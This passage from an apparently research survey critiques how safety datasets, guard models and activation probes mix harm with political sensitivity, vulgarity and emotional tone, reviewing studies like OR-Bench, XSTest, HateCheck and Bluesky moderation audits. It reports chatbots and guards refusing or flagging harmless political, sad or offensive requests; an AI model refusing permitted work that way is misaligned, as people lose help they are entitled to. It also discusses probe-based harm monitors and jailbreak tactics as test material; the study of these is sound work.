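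A developer can find out which explanation fits a group of annotators by asking them to name the victim, the damage and its likelihood, and then changing a fact that affects only the risk. For example, a second version of the dog story could add that a vet had tested the meat and found it safe. Annotators worried about disease should then lower their harm ratings, while those reacting out of disgust should hardly change theirs. The cockroach experiment is similar, but people may refuse a drink they know is safe, so their refusal does not show that they still thought it dangerous.

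### Annotators' attitudes

The stories are much stranger than most of what annotators read, so ratings of online posts are closer evidence. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people of varied backgrounds and politics to rate how toxic such posts were. Some posts attacked Black people, some were in African American English, and some were vulgar. More conservative annotators, and those who agreed more with racist statements, were less likely to rate the attacks on Black people as toxic but more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

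These annotators were more lenient on one kind of post and harsher on the other, so a difference in overall strictness cannot explain the pattern. Averaging the labels of many annotators would not remove the problem if most of them shared the same attitude. But toxicity is broader than harm and includes rudeness, so an annotator who rates a harmless vulgar post as toxic may be following the instructions correctly.

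### Rules that call disputed or distasteful content unsafe

Annotators can agree perfectly and still produce labels that mix harm with other properties if their instructions mix them. An example is the Chinese moderation dataset used in *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026), a method for training language models to moderate text by comparing it with earlier cases. The dataset contains social media posts and other texts in five harmful categories and one harmless category.

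The politics category covers content that breaks political compliance requirements or contains "sensitive ideological elements". Neither condition mentions damage to anyone, yet politics is the largest category, with 4,378 of the 12,426 harmful texts (35%). Pornography, which the dataset defines as sexually explicit content intended to arouse, makes up another 20%. Only the definition of violence, the smallest category at 12%, mentions physical harm.

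Many texts about politics or sex endanger people, and the other categories, bias and gambling, can also involve serious damage. A reader therefore cannot tell from the definitions how many texts are harmless. But an annotator could apply the politics rule correctly without considering whether anyone was at risk.

Individual labels for bias raise a similar problem. The definition requires a discriminatory generalisation or stereotype about a group. In one text, the writer complains that an online forum contains many posts that look down on Black people, and asks whether such discrimination isn't typical of the right wing. The dataset labels this as bias, perhaps because of the remark about the right. Another text, also labelled as bias, says that people instinctively link Africa with poverty and Dubai with wealth, but the writer seems to be describing the stereotype, not endorsing it. Yet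 a complaint that someone had needlessly mentioned a roommate's home region is labelled harmless. These examples don't make clear how the dataset distinguishes prejudice from talk about prejudice.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* how much image labels can change when only the labelling rule changes. They made pairs of nearly identical images by editing the offending part out of an unsafe one, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators labelled the same 62 pairs under five policies. The share of images labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest.

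The second-strictest policy bars content that "aesthetically glorifies sadness, hopelessness, or self-harm". This clause puts an unpleasant mood and a danger to life under one label, so a melancholy portrait could receive the same label as a picture that encourages cutting. The strictest policy also bars images of profound despair that do not offer faith as the solution. Emotional tone is therefore a confound, and the Chinese dataset does not address it. Other clauses ban controversial or taboo content, such as questioning the legitimacy of the state and pictures of a kiss.

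Piao and colleagues had Google's Gemini model generate these policies to test whether image filters could follow unfamiliar rules, and no company uses them. The policies are evidence of how a rule can affect labels, but not of how often real rules bar sadness. Piao and colleagues describe the second-strictest policy as close to widely accepted norms, but that is doubtful because the policy also bans health information that lacks state approval.

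Some company policies explicitly restrict controversial or distasteful content. Piao and colleagues also test their filter on UnsafeBench, an older image collection whose nine unsafe classes include "Shocking" and "Political" as well as violence and self-harm. The classes come from OpenAI's content policy for the image generator DALL-E. A company may have good reasons to keep shocking or political pictures off its service, such as protecting its reputation or complying with local law. But when a researcher merges the classes into one "unsafe" label, as with BeaverTails and similar text datasets, that label mixes danger to people with unpleasantness and controversy.

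A labelling rule can also separate danger from offensiveness. One of Gemini's more permissive policies allows a photograph of protesters burning a national flag but bars flag desecration combined with a call to kill officials. The most permissive one allows a hateful political cartoon unless it includes someone's home address and a call to go there. In both cases the offensive element stays the same and the label changes only when someone is in danger. The most permissive policy is still a poor definition of harm, because it required annotators to label images of self-harm as safe.

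### Labels from language models

Developers increasingly have language models apply the rules, as Cui and colleagues did for OR-Bench. A model given a written rule may still apply its own standard of harm. Wu and colleagues asked several general-purpose models to sort texts into the six categories of the Chinese dataset. They measured agreement with the existing labels by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is lower when a model misses texts in a category or wrongly includes others. GPT-4 scored 93 on gambling but 59 on politics. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, scored 95 on gambling and 79 on politics.

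A model could apply the ordinary meaning of harm correctly and still score low on politics, because it would lose points whenever it passed a harmless post that the dataset flags as politically sensitive. Llama Guard 3, which was built around a different list of hazards, scored only 12 on politics. Wu and colleagues attribute its weak results mainly to differences between its training data and real moderation data.

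Language models can also add their own confounds. DeepSeek R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, classified the sentence "Every Indian person I know dances upon hearing music" as discriminatory, though the dataset labels it harmless. Wu and colleagues think the model treated the mention of a group as a sign of prejudice. But the sentence does generalise about Indians, so a stricter reader might also call it discriminatory.

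A language model's explanations are not an independent check on the labels. Wu and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 write a justification for each training text and compared its conclusion with the existing label. When the two differed, they prompted the model to reconsider. If the new justification matched the label, that may only be because the prompt implied which answer was expected.

### From labels to a trained detector

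Merging the five harmful categories of the Chinese dataset would affect a detector in two ways. Suppose, for simplicity, that none of the politics texts endangers anyone and all the other harmful texts do. Let u again be the vector for harm and let c be a perpendicular vector for political sensitivity. The difference in means is then

d = 0.65u + 0.35c.

Because 35% of the texts labelled "harmful" contain no harm, the direction includes some of c and less of u. If u has length 1 and c has length 2, a harmless but politically sensitive text scores 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, while the burglar's question scores 0.65. Wu and colleagues gave every category the same number of training texts, which reduces the politics share to 20%. Both texts then score 0.8.

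Balancing the data further cannot solve the problem unless the labels change. A detector would learn to ignore political sensitivity from harmless texts that are politically sensitive, but the dataset's definitions count every such text as harmful. On a test set labelled by the same rule, flagging these harmless texts would even be scored as correct. The developer has to relabel the politics texts by whether they endanger anyone, or leave them out.

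None of this proves that a particular model has learned to treat controversial or distasteful text as dangerous. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the Chinese labels, and its score on politics rose from 55 to 83. The model clearly learned to predict the label, but it could have relied on the names of politicians, criticism of the government or real calls to violence.

Some labels also change a model much less than others. Piao and colleagues fine-tuned an image model separately on each policy's labels. Training on the strictest policy raised the model's agreement with that policy from 70 to 84, while training on the policy that bars glorified sadness raised agreement only from 71 to 74. Neither figure measures how the model treated sad pictures specifically.

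## False alarms of moderation systems on offensive and political text

A developer can test whether a detector reacts to offensive words or disputed subjects by giving it harmless texts that contain them and counting how many it flags. Researchers were doing this before guard models existed. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) examined a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments, largely because people used it as an insult.

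A gap of 2.5 percentage points would hardly affect a difference in means, but a fitted classifier responds to the ratio, which was at least six to one. Dixon and colleagues reduced the errors by adding harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the identity terms, so that the classifier had more exceptions to learn from.

Paul Röttger, who later led the work on XSTest, and colleagues (2021) turned such checks into a standard test called *HateCheck*. It has 29 kinds of short test case, each testing one thing a hate-speech detector should handle. One kind contains swearing that is not hateful, and another contains hateful swearing about a protected group. A detector that reacts only to the swear words will fail one of the two. Other kinds contain counter-speech, in which the writer quotes or refers to a hateful statement to condemn it. Detectors of the time often labelled counter-speech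 as hate. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) note in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* that language models still have trouble telling the use of a sensitive term from a mention of it, and so mislabel some counter-speech.

### Guard models on requests that sound harmful

OR-Bench's prompts, which automated moderators passed as safe, allow a similar check on guard models. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, a paper mainly about chip design, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) ran six guards on OR-Bench's hard subset and on PHTest, another collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. They also measured the guards' agreement with existing labels, again as F1, on seven public collections of English prompts.

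| Guard model | Flagged in OR-Bench's hard subset | Flagged in PHTest | F1 on English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 90.5% | 17.8% | 86.3 |
| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 82.2% | 23.8% | 89.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 72.7% | 29.2% | 88.1 |
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard (1.7B) | 14.9% | 20.0% | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 10.6% | 6.8% | 75.8 |
| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (4B) | 7.2% | 9.8% | 88.9 |

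Manohararajah and Thangarasa built the two Polyglot guards, so they have an interest in the comparison. Their guards also compare much better with other guards on OR-Bench's hard prompts than on PHTest. The larger one flagged about an eleventh as many hard OR-Bench prompts as the Qwen3Guard of the same size, but about two-fifths as many PHTest prompts. The smaller one flagged far fewer hard prompts than gpt-oss-safeguard, but slightly more PHTest prompts. All of OR-Bench's safe prompts are public, so any developer can train a guard on requests much like the hard ones. A low flag rate on the hard prompts may therefore be a poor guide to how often a guard flags other harmless requests.

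The high rates should also be treated with caution, because some of the hard prompts are probably mislabelled. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain a rate of 90.5%, because Llama-3.1-405B refused only 6% of the subset.

Qwen3Guard and the Polyglot guards can answer "Controversial" as well as "Safe" or "Unsafe". The Polyglot guards use this label for harm that depends on context, audience or jurisdiction, not for disputed topics. For the F1 scores, Manohararajah and Thangarasa counted "Controversial" as safe or unsafe on each collection, whichever gave the guard a higher score. If the false-alarm figures count it as unsafe, some of Qwen3Guard's false alarms are requests that it marked only as "Controversial".

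Llama Guard 4 has few false alarms on both collections, partly because it flags so little. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, its F1 was 51, while Qwen3Guard's larger version scored 83. A guard that flagged nothing would have no false alarms, so a developer has to consider the false alarm rate alongside the number of unsafe prompts the guard misses.

### Ordinary requests

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards made by other groups on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. The safe prompts were more ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Three language models confirmed or changed the labels by majority vote. PolyGuard-8B, which had the best F1, flagged 9.1% of the safe prompts and missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones. The ShieldGemma guards and Llama Guard 2 flagged safe prompts much more often than they missed unsafe ones.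 Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard missed unsafe prompts more often than they flagged safe ones.

The published F1 scores also limit how high some of the other false-positive rates can be. About 57% of the prompts were unsafe. With an F1 of 88, the 4B version of Qwen3Guard can have flagged no more than about 35% of the safe prompts, even if it caught every unsafe one. Gpt-oss-safeguard scored 87 and missed a larger share of the unsafe prompts than it flagged of the safe ones, so its false-positive rate must be below about 15%. Both limits are far below the same guards' rates on OR-Bench's hard subset.

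This does not mean that the guards handle offensive or political text well, because the safe prompts in *TRACE* are a sample of everyday requests, few of which are likely to be offensive or political. The unsafe prompts came from a different collection, S-Eval, which includes deliberate attempts to trick a model, so a guard could separate many of them from the safe prompts by style. The same problem arises when a developer trains a probe on AdvBench and Alpaca.

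Wu, Chen and colleagues report that gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a conversation giving a general overview of investment products because it misclassified the overview as unqualified financial advice. Such an overview isn't unpleasant, taboo or alarming, so a false alarm can come from a subject that developers have listed as risky. They also report that the guard passed crude, sexually suggestive comic fiction that the benchmark labels unsafe. If the fiction endangered nobody, the guard correctly treated it as harmless, and the benchmark counted a taboo as a harm.

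The false alarm rate in actual use can be much lower than any of these. Manohararajah and Thangarasa cite Anthropic's own report that, over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, its newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Those classifiers cover a narrower range of dangers than a general guard does, and most chatbot users don't ask about anything close to those dangers.

### Posts on Bluesky

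In both guard comparisons, language models supplied many of the labels. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) used human labels instead in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, in four groups of 1,000. Two of them judged each post separately against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The team then gave the full policy to four general-purpose models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6, and asked them to judge the same posts.

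Majumdar and colleagues report each model's precision (the share of its flags that were correct) and recall (the share of violating posts it caught). These figures and the number of violating posts in each group give approximate false-positive rates.

| Group of posts | Posts people judged acceptable | Share of those flagged by the four models |
|---|---|---|
| From verified news, academic, government and similar accounts | 1,000 | 0% |
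| Chosen at random | 973 | 2–4% |
| Not flagged by Bluesky, but similar in meaning to posts it had flagged | 654 | 11–18% |
| Flagged by Bluesky | 163 | 67–75% |

The false-alarm rate rises steeply as acceptable posts more closely resemble forbidden ones. In the last group, the models repeated most of the mistakes that Bluesky's system had made, if the human labels are correct. The models and Bluesky's system may be reacting to the same misleading properties. But these posts are also the most likely to be borderline, and other annotators might have judged some of them forbidden.

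No model flagged any posts from the first group, news organisations and governments, although they post about wars, crimes and elections. These models apparently do not flag sober reports on grim or disputed subjects, such as a killing, when they have a detailed policy to follow. The result is less informative about angry or vulgar posts, which such accounts rarely publish.

Most flags can be wrong even when the false-positive rate is low. GPT-5.6 flagged about 4% of the acceptable random posts, but only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so its wrong flags outnumbered its right ones by more than two to one. Gemini 3.5 did best, but only 55% of its flags were correct.

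Bluesky's policy covers more than danger to people. Four of the nine labels in the study concern sexual content or nudity, and one is "rude". The false alarms are therefore errors in applying Bluesky's rules, and a correct flag may fall on a post that harms nobody. The models also often disagreed about rudeness, with Gemma 4 labelling some posts rude that Qwen3.5 considered safe. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for the rule behind each of these decisions, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen3.5 more often cited the exceptions. Both models seem to have noticed the offensive language and disagreed about whether the rules allowed it.

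When the models were given only the names and short descriptions of the labels, they flagged many more random posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules about what each label covers roughly halved the number of flags. So some false alarms occur because a model applies too strict a standard when the rule is vague, and a developer can remove those without retraining the model. Llama Guard was an exception. Its F1 on the random posts was only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it was built from, and giving it the full policy did not close the gap.

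### Mixed causes and emotional tone

A count of false alarms on whole texts does not show which property of the texts caused them. If a guard flags the complaint "This bloody train is late again and I am sick of it", the swear word, the anger, or the two together could have caused the error. HateCheck's test of harmless swearing has the same limitation wherever the swearing expresses annoyance. A guard that flags 24% of PHTest might be reacting to alarming words, sensitive subjects, or real doubt about what the user intends.

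None of the audits described here varies emotional tone while holding the rest of the text fixed. PHTest and OR-Bench are of little use for measuring the effect of tone because their prompts are mostly neutral. The Bluesky posts must vary a good deal in tone, but Majumdar and colleagues grouped them by how Bluesky had treated them or who had posted them, so their rates don't separate out sad or angry posts.

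Tone matters most for people in distress who are not in danger. Someone who writes that she has cried every evening since her divorce may show no sign of wanting to hurt herself. To test whether a guard flags messages like hers because of their tone, an auditor would need to pair many of them with calm versions that describe the same events in nearly the same words. An angry complaint to a landlord would need a polite version with the same demands. If the guard flags the distressed and angry versions more often, tone is the likely cause. A single false-alarm rate for "harmless but emotional" messages would not separate tone from topic, because people in distress also mention death, illness and violence more than others do.

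### Safety refusals and political censorship

A chatbot may also refuse a harmless political question for reasons unrelated to danger. Yadav and colleagues define a refusal as any case in which a model declines to answer, and censorship as a refusal caused by the prompt's political sensitivity. They leave out subtler kinds of censorship, such as an answer that omits an inconvenient event.

To tell the two apart, they built a set of 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that the platform X had removed or withheld, either under its own rules or at a government's request. The other half came from a list of questions that are sensitive in China, on subjects such as Tibet and the Hong Kong protests. A language model adapted these questions to five other countries. It also rewrote the material to make the sensitive point explicit.

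The first test kept the political subject but removed the request. Yadav and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract each prompt's topics, then asked seven chatbots whether they could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal as censorship because the question contained no dangerous request. Refusals fell sharply in every model. GPT-4o refused 37% of the original prompts and 7% of the topic-only versions. The rate fell from 32% to 1% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 26% to 12% for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1.

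The masked refusals are fairly good evidence that merely mentioning some subjects is enough to stop a model from answering, though they are not conclusive, because an extracted topic might itself be a call to violence. The refusals that disappeared are harder to interpret. The original prompts have no labels for harm, and some came from tweets that had broken platform rules and were then made more explicit. A model may have been right to refuse them, so its refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate.

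Yadav and colleagues go further and suggest that most refusals by DeepSeek R1 and the small model Llama 3.1 8B are censorship. Their figures do not support "most", because each model refused masked prompts less than half as often as original ones. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is especially unreliable. Its 27% refusal rate on masked prompts is based on only 13% of its replies, because the other 87% were irrelevant or merely repeated the question.

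The second test changed the models' activations instead of the prompts. The researchers used LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear probe would need to recognise a chosen concept. To separate political content from sensitive content in general, they compared 150 political prompts with 150 prompts about subjects that are taboo in some culture but not political. After the erasure, the share of political prompts refused fell from 63% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 21% to 9% for OLMo 7B, another small model.

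The drop in Llama 3.1 8B suggests that its refusals depend heavily on information about politics. But the two sets of prompts may also differ in other ways, such as hostility, and LEACE would remove those differences too. Erasure can also damage a model. Llama Guard 3 labelled 44% of the political prompts unsafe before the erasure and produced no usable output after it. A damaged model might refuse requests less often only because it no longer processes them properly. Ruling this out would require erasing an unrelated concept and checking that refusals stay about the same.

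Yadav and colleagues also tried PromptGuard, which detects attempts to manipulate a model. It labelled 96% of the prompts malicious both before and after the erasure, and labelled nearly all the others as a second kind of manipulation attempt. The researchers take the unchanged 96% as a sign that PromptGuard is insensitive to political context, but because it flagged almost every prompt, the result cannot show whether political context makes a difference.

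Comparing models that share an origin is another way to separate censorship from safety. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for topics that several chatbots refuse to discuss, counting a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of six requests about it. Llama 3.3 70B and the version of DeepSeek R1 derived from it both refused requests about fraud, weapons and human trafficking, but only the DeepSeek model refused topics such as protests, human rights and the Chinese political system. This difference probably comes from the DeepSeek model's later training, though Rager and colleagues note that their method cannot show whether a developer intended it.

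All these prompts are about sensitive subjects, and few resemble what people write when they are angry with a government. "The minister is a coward and a liar, and her whole party should be thrown out" is harsh political criticism that puts nobody in danger. None of the 2026 audits discussed here reports how often a model classifies such statements as safe. The Bluesky study comes closest, since its random sample of posts surely includes some, but it does not give a separate false-positive rate for them. The categories of some guards are a reason for concern. The Polyglot guards, for example, have a category for political sensitivity alongside those for violence and self-harm.

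### Negative sentiment and censorship in China

If censors mainly removed negative posts, controversy and emotional tone would be hard to separate in any data based on their decisions. Rager and colleagues write that negative sentiment is the strongest predictor of censorship, but the two studies they cite are weak support for such a strong claim. Both studies, one by Ng and colleagues and the other by Navaki Arefi and colleagues, examine Weibo, a Chinese social network.

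Navaki Arefi and Tschantz (2019), in *Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo*, sorted censored and uncensored posts into 14 topics that might attract censorship. They found that sentiment was the only indicator of censorship that was consistent across the topics. A consistent indicator can still be weak. For example, if censors deleted 52% of negative posts about protests and 48% of other posts about protests, but 7% and 5% for rainstorms, they would delete negative posts more often in both topics, but the topic would matter far more. The real pattern may be similar, since the published version of the study reports that censors often removed posts about protests and politicians, and less often those about crises such as rainstorms.

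Ng and colleagues compared censored and uncensored posts on the same sensitive subjects. They relate censorship mainly to whether a post could stir people to act together, as in a riot or a demonstration. This idea comes from *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013). On this account, censors may leave up a bitter complaint about an official but remove a cheerful invitation to a march.

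Other research on Weibo also found sentiment to be a modest factor in censorship. *Linguistic Characteristics of Censorable Language on SinaWeibo* (2018) looked for properties of wording that predict censorship whatever the topic, and found that the strongest was how easy a post is to read. Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, summarises a pilot study from the same year in which sentiment scores alone identified censored posts with only 57% accuracy. The average negative score was 53.9% for censored posts and 49.3% for uncensored ones, a difference too small to be useful for predicting whether any single post will be censored.

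Even this small difference may not be about emotional tone. Burnham's experiment with tweets about politicians showed that "sentiment" often mixes emotion with opinion. A calm post that opposes a new law might therefore count as negative because of its opinion, and censors might remove it for the same reason. To isolate tone, a researcher would have to compare angry and non-angry posts that take the same position on the same subject.

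## Probes compared with word counts and tested on new data

A probe uses a model's activations instead of words, so it could detect danger that a word count would miss. Two checks help show whether it does. One is to see whether the probe beats a text-only baseline trained on the same labels. The other is to test the probe on texts from a source that supplied none of its training data.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found an example of why a probe has to be both compared with word counts and tested on new data. Every AdvBench request ended with a full stop, while almost none of the Alpaca instructions ended with any punctuation, so a classifier that used only the end of the prompt separated the two collections with an AUROC above 0.99. A probe trained on the same prompts could score as well without using any information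 about harm. But no prompt in HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, ended with punctuation, so the same classifier would have detected none of them. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any direction.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*False Sense of Security* ran both checks on widely used datasets. The study paired harmful collections with harmless ones, trained a probe on each pair, and kept a fifth of the prompts for testing. Every probe classified more than 98% of these test prompts correctly. The study also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which scores a prompt by how much more often its words and short phrases appear in harmful training prompts than in harmless ones. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%.

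Most of the probes used the model's last layer. But probes trained on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the prompt, were 94% to 98% accurate. So a near-perfect score on data like these is weak evidence that a model represents what a request would lead to.

The researchers then trained probes for seven models on Alpaca and one of two harmful collections, and tested them on three collections not used in training. The table gives the range across the seven models.

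| Harmful training collection | Correct on familiar prompts | Harmless Dolly prompts passed | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whether or not they were. Larger models did not solve the problem, and the probe for Llama 3.1 70B caught fewer harmful prompts than the one for Llama 3.1 8B in all four comparisons. Wu and Wei found that errors fell as models grew, but they trained their probes on pairs of nearly identical texts. A better representation of harm may not help a probe much if its training data contain easier cues.

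### Cleaned and paraphrased prompts

The cleaned prompts, such as the bomb question that GPT-4o had turned into one about bread, give more direct evidence of what the probes had learned. The probes classified at least 98.6% of the original test prompts correctly, but they raised false alarms on 63% to 92% of the cleaned ones, which should contain nothing alarming. The phrasing, rather than unpleasantness, must have caused these false alarms, because a request for help with baking is not unpleasant.

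Some of the cleaned prompts may not be natural English, because the researchers asked for replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, such as "book" for "bomb". But odd wording alone would not explain why the probes treated the cleaned prompts as harmful, since the same kind of probe classified most unfamiliar text as harmless.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of the new versions as harmless. *False Sense of Security* treats this as confirmation that the probes rely on "instructional patterns". This is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a probe that classifies most unfamiliar text as harmless would produce the same result. The researchers paraphrased only the harmless versions. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would have shown whether the probes still caught those or had stopped flagging anything.

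The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. The researchers plausibly attribute this to alarming words such as "kill". But the safe prompts are also short questions, while the harmless examples in a probe trained with Alpaca are mainly instructions, so the probe may be responding to the question format. A better test of the words would compare "How do I kill a Python process?" with "How do I stop a Python process?".

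When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use this understanding, which would mean the fault is in the probes rather than the representations. They may be right, but this test used Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose safe and harmful prompts differ so much in wording that a model could do well with a shallow notion of harm. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts and XSTest would have been more informative.

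### Probes trained on XSTest

Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, where the alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts. He tested each probe on types of prompt it had not seen in training. For example, if the test included safe questions that used "kill" in a harmless sense, the training data contained neither those questions nor their unsafe contrasts. He then retrained each probe on all of XSTest and tested it on OR-Bench, using the hard prompts as harmless examples and the toxic prompts as harmful ones.

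| Detector | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Hard OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Best text-only baseline | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported |

The best baseline used short sequences of characters, and did better than baselines using single words (0.679) or prompt length (0.508). On XSTest, every probe beat this baseline on all eight groups of held-out prompts, which is good evidence that the activations contained useful information that the baseline could not extract from the text. On OR-Bench, the advantage was still 0.20 for the largest model, but only 0.03 for Llama.

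The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the hard prompts, which sound harmful but passed moderation, and 0% to 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A sensitive subject or an alarming word therefore made a false alarm much more likely. But the probes flagged more of the toxic prompts, 59% to 81%, so they were not responding to the sensitive subject alone. Mislabelled prompts may account for some of the false alarms, but differences in emotional tone probably do not, because the prompts are mostly neutral.

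### How much of the failure is a misplaced threshold

Some of these failures may come from scores that are higher or lower overall in a new collection, which a new threshold would correct.

Tsatsos applied the same probes to versions of the four models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its reasoning model, R1. AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most about 0.04, but the share of hard prompts flagged rose to between 38% and 68%. The ranking barely changed, so most of the extra false alarms came from a shift in the scores.

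He also tried a threshold that flagged 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. It flagged only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, far fewer than the default threshold did. Part of the gap may come from overfitting, since these probes were trained on all of XSTest and a probe tends to give its training texts more extreme scores than new ones.

A better threshold would not have made these probes accurate on OR-Bench, though. Their AUROC there means a harmless prompt outscored a toxic one in 16% to 33% of pairs, and no threshold can classify both prompts in such a pair correctly.

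*False Sense of Security* reports accuracy but not AUROC, so it is harder to tell how much the threshold contributed to the collapse there. When trained on ForbiddenQuestions, the probe for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 caught none of the HarmBench prompts but flagged 10.2% of the harmless Dolly prompts. Those Dolly prompts must have scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so at least 10.2% of HarmBench-Dolly pairs are in the wrong order. AUROC is therefore at most 0.90, and could be much lower.

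There are 28 such comparisons, from seven models, two training collections and two harmful test collections. In 14 of them, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful prompts. If the harmful prompts' scores were higher but equally spread out, the probe would flag a larger share of the harmful prompts at any threshold. So a misplaced threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation in these 14, although Dolly's scores may just be more spread out.

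*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) measured the ranking directly, testing 15 models on 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful requests used slang or technical terms, came with a persuasive argument, or contained jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules). Some of the harmless requests contained the same tactics, and others were Alpaca instructions with one or two words changed to sound violent or criminal.

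The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on prompts like their training data. On the reworded prompts, the median for a linear probe was 0.809, which is much worse but still far better than chance. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, a well-placed threshold would classify about 73% of each class correctly at this AUROC. The probes in *False Sense of Security* caught between 0% and 43% of unfamiliar harmful prompts. If those probes ranked prompts about this well, much of the drop in detection came from a misplaced threshold and the rest from worse ranking.

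### Comparison with stronger baselines

Mishra and colleagues also compared probes with two kinds of text classifier trained on the same examples. One kind used counts of words and word pairs, and the other used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate small model computes to summarise a text. With 2,000 training examples per class, the word-count classifiers had a median AUROC of 0.75 and the embedding classifiers had a median of 0.794.

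The linear probe's score of 0.809 was clearly better than that of the word counts, with a reliable advantage in 14 of the 15 models, but hardly better than that of the embeddings. This suggests that the activations of a large chatbot added little to what a small general-purpose model could extract from the same text. It doesn't show that the probe was only counting words, because embeddings also reflect meaning. The probe clearly beat the embeddings only on harmful requests with a persuasive argument, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher and the advantage held in all 15 models.

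Not every probe beat the word counts. Latent Guard, which Zhao and others built, compares a prompt's activation at each layer with the average harmful and average harmless activations. With the same 2,000 examples per class, its median AUROC was only 0.65, well below that of the word counts. At its published threshold, it was also near chance at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when both contained jailbreak tactics. Mishra and colleagues point out that a new threshold would catch more harm only by raising more false alarms, because the scores of the two classes overlap so much.

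Latent Guard did much better when it used the activation just before the model begins its reply instead of the one at the end of the request. With the threshold set so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, it caught 44% of the harmful prompts, while the model refused 32%. But the score from this activation also tracked whether that particular model would refuse, even among prompts that the same number of other models had refused, so the activation also contains information about what the model is about to do.

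Part of the improvement also came from an imperfect method of counting refusals, which relied on set phrases in the replies. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that had been counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were incomplete, sanitised, or refusals in different words. A detector that tracks refusal will also repeat the model's mistakes. If the model refuses a harmless question about a political protest, the detector is likely to label the question harmful.

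### The claim that harmful intent is recoverable

Llorente-Saguer reports the most favourable results on new data. He fitted a direction for each of 12 small models, using only 100 AdvBench requests and 100 Alpaca instructions, then tested it on harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which he had not used for fitting. Average AUROC was about 0.96 when he compared these requests with other Alpaca instructions, and 0.979 and 0.975 when he compared them with XSTest's safe prompts. Results were nearly the same in versions of the models that could no longer refuse, so the direction does not depend on a working refusal mechanism.

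XSTest's safe prompts were easier to separate from the harmful requests than ordinary instructions were, which is surprising because the safe prompts contain alarming words. The direction may ignore such words, or sentence form may have helped, since XSTest consists of questions while the harmful collections consist mostly of instructions. The experiments included only the safe half of XSTest. Adding the unsafe half, which also consists of questions, would help decide between these explanations. The probes that Tsatsos tested on both halves had a lower AUROC, though he used different models and training data.

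A text-only baseline would also help. Llorente-Saguer mainly compares the direction with a random one, with two directions fitted only to harmless prompts, and with how improbable the prompt is under the model. None of these baselines is trained on the words of labelled prompts. Removing the final punctuation eliminated one easy cue, but AdvBench and Alpaca also differ in vocabulary and subject.

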